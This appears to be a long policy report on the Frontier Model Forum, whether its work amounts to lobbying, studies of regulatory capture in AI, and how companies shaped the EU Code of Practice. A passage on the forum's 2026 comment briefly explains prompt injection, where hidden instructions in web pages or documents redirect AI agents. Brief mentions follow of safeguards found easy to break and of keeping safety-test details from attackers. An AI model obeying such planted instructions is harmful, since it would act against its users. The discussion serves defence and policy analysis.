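The forum provides reputational cover only if officials, customers or investors trust a member more than a non-member that behaves equally well, so weak promises alone do not prove that it does. Researchers could test this by giving officials two descriptions of the same developer, identical except that one mentions forum membership, and asking how closely the developer in each one needs supervising. They could also compare responses to similar lapses. If a member and a non-member both published a safety report late, and legislators pursued only the non-member, membership would be giving some protection.

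Both tests need a reliable measure of how companies behave, and public documents are a poor measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors check companies' safety claims with deep access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". If officials trusted members more than non-members but audits found members no safer, the critics would have a strong case. If members did better in the audits, some of the extra trust would be deserved.

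The White House scores count against the simplest version of the charge. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting chemical companies, whereas the forum's members were the companies that could best document their promises. But Google scored 77%, and FAR.AI later found its safeguards easy to break. An official who took that score, or Google's membership in the forum, as a sign of strong safeguards would have been wrong, though there is no direct evidence that any official made this mistake.

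Anthropic's reputation for safety has not protected it from criticism by experts. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about the risks of Anthropic's work, published the day before the company's shares began trading and signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the campaign. Experts who follow AI closely are the least likely to take membership of an industry body as proof of care, so their distrust is weak evidence of how a legislator or corporate buyer sees the forum.

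## What does the Frontier Model Forum ask of governments, and is that lobbying?

The Frontier Model Forum mostly asks governments for more research, more capacity to test AI models and better voluntary guidance. In its published submissions, it does not ask for binding duties on its members or for federal preemption of state laws. US law treats almost none of this as lobbying, so the forum's statement that it does not lobby is probably true in the legal sense. In the everyday sense, the forum does lobby, though its requests are fairly mild.

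### Legal definitions of lobbying

As a 501(c)(6) business league, the forum may lobby without limit on matters that affect its members' common interests, whereas a US charity can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much. The forum's restraint is therefore voluntary. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee that the forum "has a policy against lobbying". The statement on the forum's website doesn't define "lobbying".

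Under tax law, a company can't deduct the part of its fees that a business league spends on lobbying. The league has to tell its members how large that part is or pay a tax itself, unless it lobbied only through its own staff and spent no more than $2,000 in the year. On its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which Siviq republishes, the forum reported that it met this condition. A body that spent nothing on lobbying would also meet it, so this doesn't show that the forum lobbied. The return also reveals little about the forum's later conduct, because the period ended before its first listed comment to a US agency.

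The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines lobbying differently. It covers communications with members of Congress, their staff, and certain executive officials, mostly senior or politically appointed, about laws, rules and policies. It exempts testimony to congressional committees and comments responding to an agency's public notice. The forum's published submissions therefore almost certainly fall outside the Act. So would a conversation with a career scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

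Tax law has no similar exemption for voluntary testimony, but it generally counts a statement to Congress as lobbying only if the speaker takes a view on specific legislation. Meserole took no position on any bill.

Private meetings are harder to assess. An organisation that lobbies through its own staff must register under the Act only if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and employs someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying. A small body could therefore discuss a bill privately with several legislators without registering, so its absence from the US register would not prove that it never lobbied.

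The EU's Transparency Register uses a broader definition that covers position papers, consultation responses and events if their purpose is to influence EU policy. An activity can therefore count as interest representation in the EU without counting as lobbying in the United States. This means the forum could be listed in the EU register without contradicting what it says about itself in the United States.

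### The forum's requests

The Frontier Model Forum lists five comments to US agencies and one congressional testimony, but no submission to a state legislature or the EU. The table also includes the event the Forum held alongside the February 2025 AI summit in Paris.

| Date | Occasion | Main requests or topics | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | NIST draft guidance on misuse of AI models | Compare a model's risks with existing alternatives; warn against revealing too much about safety tests | Voluntary practice, with looser advice on disclosure |
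| December 2024 | US AI Safety Institute questions on chemical and biological AI | More research and threat modelling; norms for reporting test results | Public capacity and voluntary practice |
| February 2025 | Paris side event | Safety frameworks and alignment of global standards | Voluntary practice |
| March 2025 | White House AI Action Plan | Measurement science, government testing and international coordination | Public capacity |
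| September 2025 | NIST outline of a standard for testing AI | Separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI | Voluntary practice |
| March 2026 | CAISI questions on the security of AI agents | Research, evaluation methods and guidance | Public capacity and voluntary practice |
| June 2026 | House hearing on AI security | Stronger existing channels for sharing information; clearer antitrust and export-control rules | Public capacity, and possibly looser rules |

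None of these requests would impose a binding duty on the forum's members. That is only weak evidence that the forum wants to avoid regulation, because most of the consultations were about research or voluntary guidance. The forum had more room to discuss binding rules in the AI Action Plan consultation and the House hearing, and it didn't call for any.

Many of the Frontier Model Forum's requests are what one would expect from a technical body. In *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (December 2024), the Forum asked for studies of whether general-purpose models could help people use specialised biological tools to create a threat. It wanted experts with laboratory experience to help design the scenarios for these studies, which could reveal dangers that would cost its members money to fix.

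The forum's March 2026 comment was about AI agents, systems that can use tools and act on their own. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked the government to invest in research on resisting such attacks and in repeatable tests of agents' reliability. It also recommended combining fixed controls on what an agent can do with defences that rely on the model's own reasoning. Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike, none of them forum members, also argued that defences inside the model were not enough. This agreement suggests the forum's advice reflected a common technical view more than its members' interests.

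Its requests about disclosure are more ambiguous. In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) said that NIST's draft guidance should emphasize the dangers of publishing details of safety tests more. Attackers could learn how to get around safeguards, and test questions could end up in the data used to train future models, which would make the tests useless. It suggested publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest hidden. In December it said that government institutes could help set norms for what to disclose, and in March 2025 it published its own three-tier scheme, which divides test information into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see and what a company should keep private. Testifying in 2026, Meserole called for clearer rules on when the public could obtain information that companies had given the government voluntarily.

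There are good security reasons for this secrecy, but it also protects companies from criticism and makes their safety claims harder to check. Letting independent auditors see the private material would address most of the security concerns without leaving the companies to judge themselves. The forum has published a report on third-party assessments, so it does not oppose outside checks in principle.

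The forum's requests overlap most clearly with its members' commercial interests on antitrust. In his written testimony, Meserole said that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and that they clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. These are policy recommendations, though they don't concern a particular bill.

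In the hearing transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Meserole said that members had cautiously discussed how to identify adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a stronger model, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Clearer antitrust guidance might only confirm the existing limits, but it could also let competitors coordinate more closely against cheaper rivals as well as dangerous copies.

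Meserole avoided other disputed questions at the hearing. Representative Seth Magaziner asked the witnesses whether government vetting of new models should be mandatory, and Meserole did not take a side. When Magaziner asked which agency should do the vetting, Meserole praised CAISI's expertise. He also declined to say whether the United States needed a strategy for open-weight models, because the forum works on safety and security. Google's witness, Sandra Joyce, was more willing to discuss regulation in general terms, and said that AI was too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well. By not taking a side on mandatory vetting, Meserole kept his promise not to advocate, but he also put no pressure on a voluntary system under which companies can refuse.

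### What members asked for separately

The best comparison between the forum and its members comes from the AI Action Plan consultation, which both answered in March 2025. In its *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked the government to invest in measuring AI capabilities and managing severe risks. It supported voluntary testing by government experts before and after a model's release, new test facilities at bodies such as Sandia National Laboratories, and closer work with foreign institutes such as UK AISI. The response did not mention state laws.

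The Forum's members asked for much more than the Forum itself did. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, OpenAI and Google both supported federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI also wanted a voluntary partnership that would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government, and argued that companies' freedom to train on copyrighted material was a matter of national security. Google opposed mandatory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets, and wanted companies that deploy a model to be liable for its misuse in their applications. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of additional power for the AI industry by 2027 and stronger action against chip smuggling.

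The main overlap was government testing. Anthropic wanted to keep the US AI Safety Institute and give it statutory authority to test models for national security risks. Google wanted the government to work with private labs and the intelligence agencies to evaluate such risks. The forum also supported more government testing, but its response described company participation as voluntary and, unlike its member Anthropic, it did not ask for statutory authority.

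The forum's silence on preemption counts against the simplest version of the charge that it is a lobbying front. Preemption was valuable to at least two members, and the consultation was an easy opportunity to ask for it. The forum may have kept quiet because of its policy against lobbying, or because its members disagreed. Or the forum and its members may have divided the work, with companies making the controversial requests themselves and the forum preserving a reputation for neutral expertise. The published responses fit all three explanations. Internal messages coordinating the forum's response with members' lobbying would support the third.

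### The board and the budget

Four of the six directors in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report have job titles that mention policy or public affairs:

- Anthropic's head of global affairs
- Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs
- Meta's director of AI policy and governance
- OpenAI's head of national security policy

Each voting member can appoint one director, according to the tax return. Microsoft's director is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director for AI and machine learning at its cloud business.

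Critics have some reason to be suspicious of the forum, because the people who oversee its work also help manage their companies' relations with governments. They know which definitions or recommendations would help their employers, and they could influence the forum's choice of topics without changing its technical guidance.

This may also have an innocent explanation, since policy staff usually represent a company in outside organisations and sharing information with governments is part of the forum's mandate. Scientists can still do the technical work. The forum's group on biological risks, for example, met regularly with experts from inside and outside the member companies. Board minutes and early drafts could show whether directors changed the experts' advice, but the forum's list of publications includes neither.

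The forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which would fit fees of about $500,000 a company if four members paid in the first year and six in the second. For companies of this size, that is a cheap way to appear responsible. In the year to June 2024, the forum spent only about $1.03 million, including $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 (about 16%) on advertising. The return doesn't list the purpose of the advertising.

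But this was a start-up year. Meserole arrived in October 2023, and the first employee joined him in March 2024. The budget understates the resources behind the forum's work, because members contribute their own staff's time and the AI Safety Fund's grants came from a separate pool. One would also expect a small budget from an organisation that does not run large lobbying campaigns. A small budget doesn't rule out influence, because writing technical definitions costs much less than lobbying Congress.

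### Influence through definitions

An industry body can influence policy without asking a legislator for a vote. It collects its members' practices in a report and gives them names. An agency writing technical guidance may borrow from the report, especially if it has few other detailed sources. If a government contract, standard or law later refers to the agency's guidance, the members' practice becomes the test of whether other companies are careful enough.

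The terms used in a rule can change how strict it is. The forum favours measuring "marginal risk", which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines or other tools. This avoids counting information that anyone can find online as a risk of the model. But as similar models spread, each new one adds less risk by this measure, even if the total danger is rising. A rule based only on marginal risk could require fewer safeguards just when more people are able to cause harm.

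In its 2024 draft, NIST had already told developers to compare their models with alternatives, so the forum did not invent this approach. The forum asked NIST to say whether the comparison meant marginal risk, and accepted that absolute risk may be a better measure for some harms, such as bias. Even if officials later adopted the phrase "marginal risk", that would be weak evidence of the forum's influence.

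The Frontier Model Forum is open about wanting to shape the vocabulary of frontier AI frameworks. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* says that the forum aims to "develop and refine the concept" of these frameworks. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) suggests that common industry practices might help settle what baseline to compare a model with. It also says that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public discussion and a wide range of views. This concession is important because industry experts can estimate a risk but have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should bear.

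The Frontier Model Forum (2025) made its clearest attempt to turn its own work into official guidance in a September 2025 comment to NIST. It asked the agency to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI to its planned testing standard and to draw on "these and similar emerging practices", where "these" referred to practices in four of the forum's own technical reports. It also wanted the draft to go to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. If NIST and the committee agreed, practices that six companies had developed could become a worldwide reference. The comment shows that the forum sought this influence, but we would know it succeeded only if the finished standard contained wording or methods from its reports.

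The following year, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced that INCITS, an accredited US standards developer, was writing a framework for the "unique risks" of frontier AI. Meserole endorsed the project in the announcement and was listed to moderate a session on it at ANSI's July summit, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The project closely matches the forum's request for separate guidance, but the announcement does not identify who proposed it. INCITS also invited academics, civil society and government to take part, so the forum's members would not be the only authors. Successive drafts, with a record of who suggested each change, would show how much of the framework came from the forum's members.

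Meserole suggested another case of influence at the House hearing. He said the forum had called for testing expertise within government in its AI Action Plan response and was pleased when CAISI later received a larger testing role. The timing is consistent with influence, but Anthropic and several think tanks had also asked the government to keep or strengthen the institute that became CAISI. The forum may have added to the pressure, but its request alone can't explain the decision.

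Lawmakers have not always used the forum's definitions. For membership, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a model can lose its frontier status as competitors improve. The EU, California and New York use fixed computation thresholds, so a model is not exempt from their rules just because newer ones overtake it.

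## What have studies of industry influence on AI policy found?

Researchers have documented many ways AI companies try to influence policy, but the main studies do not measure how much these efforts changed policy. Most of the experts interviewed in early 2024 did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were worried about how much influence the companies had.

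### What counts as regulatory capture

In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", as quoted by Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which benefits people already in a trade by requiring newcomers to get a licence. In AI, this kind of capture would mean that leading developers obtain rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

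But a rule that favours large companies may still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that requiring tests of new drugs may improve public health on balance, even though large companies can afford the tests much more easily than small ones.

Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive capture". One possible example is federal preemption in banking, where two US agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to lenders they supervised. Critics of the Frontier Model Forum mostly fear corrosive capture.

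Stigler described industries as buying policy from politicians, but later scholars describe subtler forms of influence. In information capture, companies control what officials know by withholding facts or sending more material than anyone can check. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's assumptions, perhaps because they admire its leaders. Personal ties can have a similar effect if an official used to work for a company or hopes to work there later. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than those companies.

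Information from companies can improve a rule as well as bias it. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry that can win over an official partly by producing useful information. The industry would have less reason to produce that information if the official could not be won over, so making officials immune to capture is not always best for the public.

Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture too easily. They ask anyone who makes the charge to show three things:

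- what the public interest was, in terms that others could dispute
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Neither a benefit to industry nor a suspicious document is enough to prove capture. Almost any rule leaves somebody better off, and a document may show only what its writer expected. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often cited this letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected the commission to do. If a leaked memo showed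 an AI company praising the forum for calming the public, it would have the same weakness as evidence.

Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest US case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline market, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases. They also describe a lesser degree of capture, weak capture, in which regulation is worse than it should be but still better than none. Finding some capture is therefore not automatically a reason to abolish a rule.

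The public interest is especially hard to define in AI. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests judging it by the laws a legislature has passed. Policy is then captured when it serves the industry instead of the law's purpose. This test could work in the EU, which has an AI Act. It is less useful for the US Congress, because critics complain that Congress has not passed any law on frontier models.

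### What policy experts said

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked experts what capture of US AI policy would look like and how companies might achieve it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at civil-society organisations in the United States, the EU and Britain. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI.

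Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of these thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, far more than any other goal. Because their goals varied, experts who agreed that companies had influenced a rule might still disagree about whether the result was capture.

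The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting particular problems, safety measures or approaches to regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
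| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research centres and supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models while publicising good uses of them |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Presenting industry engineers as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Experts worried that Anthropic's first safety framework and the White House voluntary commitments would in effect set the agenda for regulation. One said that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, because it could then avoid further spending while its competitors had to catch up. Such a law might raise minimum safety standards, so it would not necessarily be regulatory capture, even if the company asked for it out of self-interest. Wei and colleagues say that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

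Another expert said that industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. This could apply to the Frontier Model Forum, which has described some of its members' shared views as an emerging industry consensus. Officials reading the forum's guidance might not notice how many developers had no part in it.

Interviews are a good way to learn about influence that happens in private. But these figures count how many interviews treated a channel as important, and experts can be wrong about how well a channel works. Showing people a list may also have prompted answers they would not have given unaided. The interviews are also almost three years old. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel, but the super PAC Leading the Future did not exist then, and more experts would probably mention donations now.

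Wei and colleagues also report that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023, and that 77% of the registered meetings senior members of the European Commission held on AI that year were with industry. Companies therefore had many more chances to make their case than other groups did, but these figures don't measure how often the companies got the policies they wanted.

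### What news reports showed

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and used it to code the articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

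The researchers drew 25 of the study's 100 articles at random from a separate set of 100 that they had collected themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. The researchers searched Google News for these, kept only results from Reuters because it rated highly for reliability, narrowed the list to 181 relevant titles and sampled from those. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as coming from around the four events, but the researchers selected only the Reuters reports that way.

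Two researchers coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Beforehand, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. Their agreement was low, so another team using the same list might well reach different totals.

The study counted 249 instances, and all but 11 of the articles contained at least one. The most common category was influence over knowledge and public debate. The second most common was evasion of the law, which included ignoring privacy or copyright rules and interpreting them in a self-serving way. The most frequent argument against regulation, found in 16% of articles, was that it stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%.

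The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters reports, although interviewees in 13 of the 17 interviews in the earlier study named advocacy as an important channel. The likely explanation is that private meetings, unlike lawsuits and fines, usually don't make the news. News coverage tends to over-represent conflict, so it is a poor guide to the less public work of a body like the forum.

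Many of the 27 mechanisms also do not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that breaks a privacy law has not changed the law, and one that exaggerates what its products can do may only be trying to attract customers. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not show whether these mechanisms affected regulation, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. Counting mechanisms in news articles cannot establish that conclusion, though there may be other grounds for it.

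Two of the mechanisms are especially relevant to industry safety bodies. "Standard setting in consortia" means that a group of companies sets practices without involving other stakeholders. The forum's guidance partly fits, because its members control the organisation but it consults outside experts. The frontier AI framework that INCITS is writing fits less well, because academics and civil society can take part. "Ethics washing" means posing as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action. How well this describes the forum's members varies by company. FAR.AI's tests broke Google's safeguards with few resources, but Anthropic's held.

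Birhane and colleagues also found companies arguing for voluntary pledges and codes of conduct instead of binding rules. This was one of the less common arguments in the articles, perhaps because companies seldom make it openly or because Reuters seldom reports it.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

Public consultations provide a more complete record of what companies say to governments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related US federal consultations. They found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did.

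Trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with companies making informal arguments and associations supplying official evidence. The forum's detailed submissions would fit that pattern. The forum also asked NIST to draw on the forum's technical reports, which was not unusual, since 56% of the organisations in the study cited their own work at least once.

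Counting citations does not measure persuasion, because a company might convince an official with a single unpublished test result or in a meeting that leaves no public record. The study also did not compare the comments with the documents that agencies later published.

Researchers have made that comparison for other US rules, with mixed results. Some studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, while others found at best weak links between commenters' requests and the content of the rules. A study of 854 federal rules found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Its author argued that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. A reference to the forum in an official document would therefore be weak evidence that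 it had changed the outcome.

*Regulating AI* (2026) studied reports by AI committees in US states and found that industry appeared to have the most central role in most of them, while fewer panels included labour organisations or community groups. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) used 857 submissions to EU consultations on AI from 2020 and 2021 to study how concerned different groups were about safety and rights. Such evidence helps trace influence only when combined with evidence of what changed and why.

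### Four questions for judging a case

A claim that the industry influenced a particular policy can be tested with four questions:

1. **Who had access?** Meeting registers, attendance lists and drafting roles can show which groups officials heard from, and at what stage.
2. **What did they ask for?** Written submissions are the best evidence, because a company can later misremember or exaggerate what it wanted.
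3. **What changed?** Comparing drafts from before and after a request can show whether officials adopted it, and whether they made the rule stronger or weaker.
4. **Does another cause explain the change?** Other groups may have made the same request, or a new government may have wanted the change anyway.

CAISI's larger testing role shows why the fourth question matters, because the forum was only one of several groups that made similar requests. Even if the forum's request made a difference, that would be influence but not capture, unless someone showed that the larger role harmed the public.

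These questions are least useful for agenda-setting, the channel experts named most often. If companies persuade officials to drop an idea before anyone writes a draft, researchers have no earlier text to compare with the final one. The EU Code of Practice is easier to study because it went through several public drafts.

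## How did AI companies shape the EU Code of Practice?

AI companies had better access to the drafting of the EU Code of Practice than most other participants, and parts of the text changed in their favor. The drafters weakened and then removed a duty to check third-party datasets for copyright problems. They also removed illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. But the Code still requires outside evaluation of those models, despite opposition from some lobbyists, and the EU can now fine developers that break the underlying law. The public evidence of lobbying concerns individual companies and a general business association, not the Frontier Model Forum.

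### What the Code is for

The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models broad but binding duties. For example, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act leaves most of the method open, and the Code supplies it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving it some other way. The law firm memo Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the Code creates no legal duties of its own. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act.

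The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks, and it covers largely the same topics as the companies' own safety frameworks.

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code, starting in September 2024. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that some 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. The experts wrote three drafts, missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

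### Who had access to the drafters

The most detailed criticism of this process comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that oppose corporate influence on policy. They interviewed insiders, analysed lobby papers and published their findings in April 2025, when the Code was in its third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concludes that large technology companies had structural advantages and used them to weaken the Code.

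Nearly 400 organisations took part, but only model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other organisations, about 350, had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where participants voted for the ones they wanted answered. These organisations could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. Sources told the campaigners that the minutes of the provider workshops never reached other participants, despite a commitment to share them.

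Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Many of these groups had one or two people following the whole process. The European Writers Council's secretary general had no full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later to find possible allies.

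Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model developers could attend. But there was a reason to hold them, since the developers knew how their own models worked and would have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

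Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some people outside the two groups praised how inclusive the process was, but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept many groups from contributing much.

Access may have become less equal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and saw the latest version of the text when others could not. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a policy non-profit. Their opinion article doesn't document the meetings, but Nemitz was unusually well placed to hear about them.

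### The consultants

The Commission also hired three outside organisations to support the drafting: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the Code. Accenture, which sells services built on the big providers' technology, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

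These ties would matter most if the consultants had influenced the code's wording. Insiders said the consultants managed participants, prepared meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A consultant could play down an objection in a summary without anyone noticing, although the campaigners found no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that ties to industry are not automatically a conflict of interest, but that these could be politically problematic.

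In June 2025 the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules. They also said the Commission had not responded to their concerns, Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported. The Ombudsman appears not to have published a finding on the complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* mentions an inquiry on a different question, whether there are gaps between the AI Act and a related code, including on reporting energy use.

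### What the lobby papers asked for

The campaigners obtained confidential papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to EU member states. Both companies used identical words to ask that the Code treat "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as an optional risk. The campaigners take this as proof that the two rivals coordinated their positions in detail. Some coordination is very likely, but the wording doesn't show how it happened. One company may have borrowed the other's text, or both may have used a draft from a trade association.

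Two other papers on the second draft are publicly available in the German parliament's lobby register. Neither lists an author. The first, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, shares several phrases with the passages campaigners quote from Google and Microsoft, such as the complaint that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. But lobbyists reuse one another's arguments, so the overlap is not enough to attribute the paper to either company. The register entry for each paper would show who filed it.

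The author of the first paper wanted the drafters to:

- delete two copyright measures, so that companies would need suitable policies but would not have to prove compliance proactively
- drop a commitment to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment
- replace detailed rules for protecting model weights with more flexible ones
- end six-monthly reports in favour of updates when a model's risks changed significantly
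- accept bug bounties and outside research as alternatives to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access

The second paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, was blunter, calling the draft's rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". It argued that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks, and that copyright checks should require only "reasonable efforts". It also warned of the burden on carmakers, banks and drug companies that adapt AI models. This warning gave governments a reason to see the Code as a problem for all of European industry.

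Some of these objections have merit. A fixed share of engineering hours is a poor measure of safety, because a company could spend those hours on badly designed tests. Accepting other objections would have made the Code easier to satisfy without clearly improving safety.

### Three provisions from draft to final text

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
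|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Evaluators get time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access on request | Outside assessment before release, with exceptions | Outside evaluation of the most advanced models, with exceptions |
| Illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | Optional | Not on the compulsory list, but companies must look for risks to fundamental rights |
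| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No such measure |

The rules on **external evaluation** changed least in the companies' favour. The final safety chapter requires a company to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as test a model itself. The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Few organisations can test frontier models, so the second exception could become a loophole, depending on how hard the Commission expects companies to look. The second lobby paper opposed any mandatory outside assessment, but the final chapter requires it unless one of these exceptions applies.

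**Discrimination** became an optional risk in the third draft, as Google and Microsoft had wanted, and the final Code partly reversed the change. Under the third draft, a company had to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. A campaigner from the rights group Article 19 objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about the change. The final Code leaves discrimination out of the four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But companies must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks, in which they have to consider risks to fundamental rights.

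Lawyers could defend either version. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Far simpler software can also discriminate when it screens job applications or benefit claims, which favours the companies' reading. Yet the same definition mentions serious effects on fundamental rights, so the Act was evidently meant to cover some risks of this kind.

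**Copyright checks** changed the most. The second draft would have required companies to investigate datasets they obtained from third parties. The third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts", the phrase used in the second lobby paper. The final chapter has five copyright measures, according to a note by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), and none requires checks on third-party datasets. This outcome matches the first lobby paper's request to delete the requirement completely.

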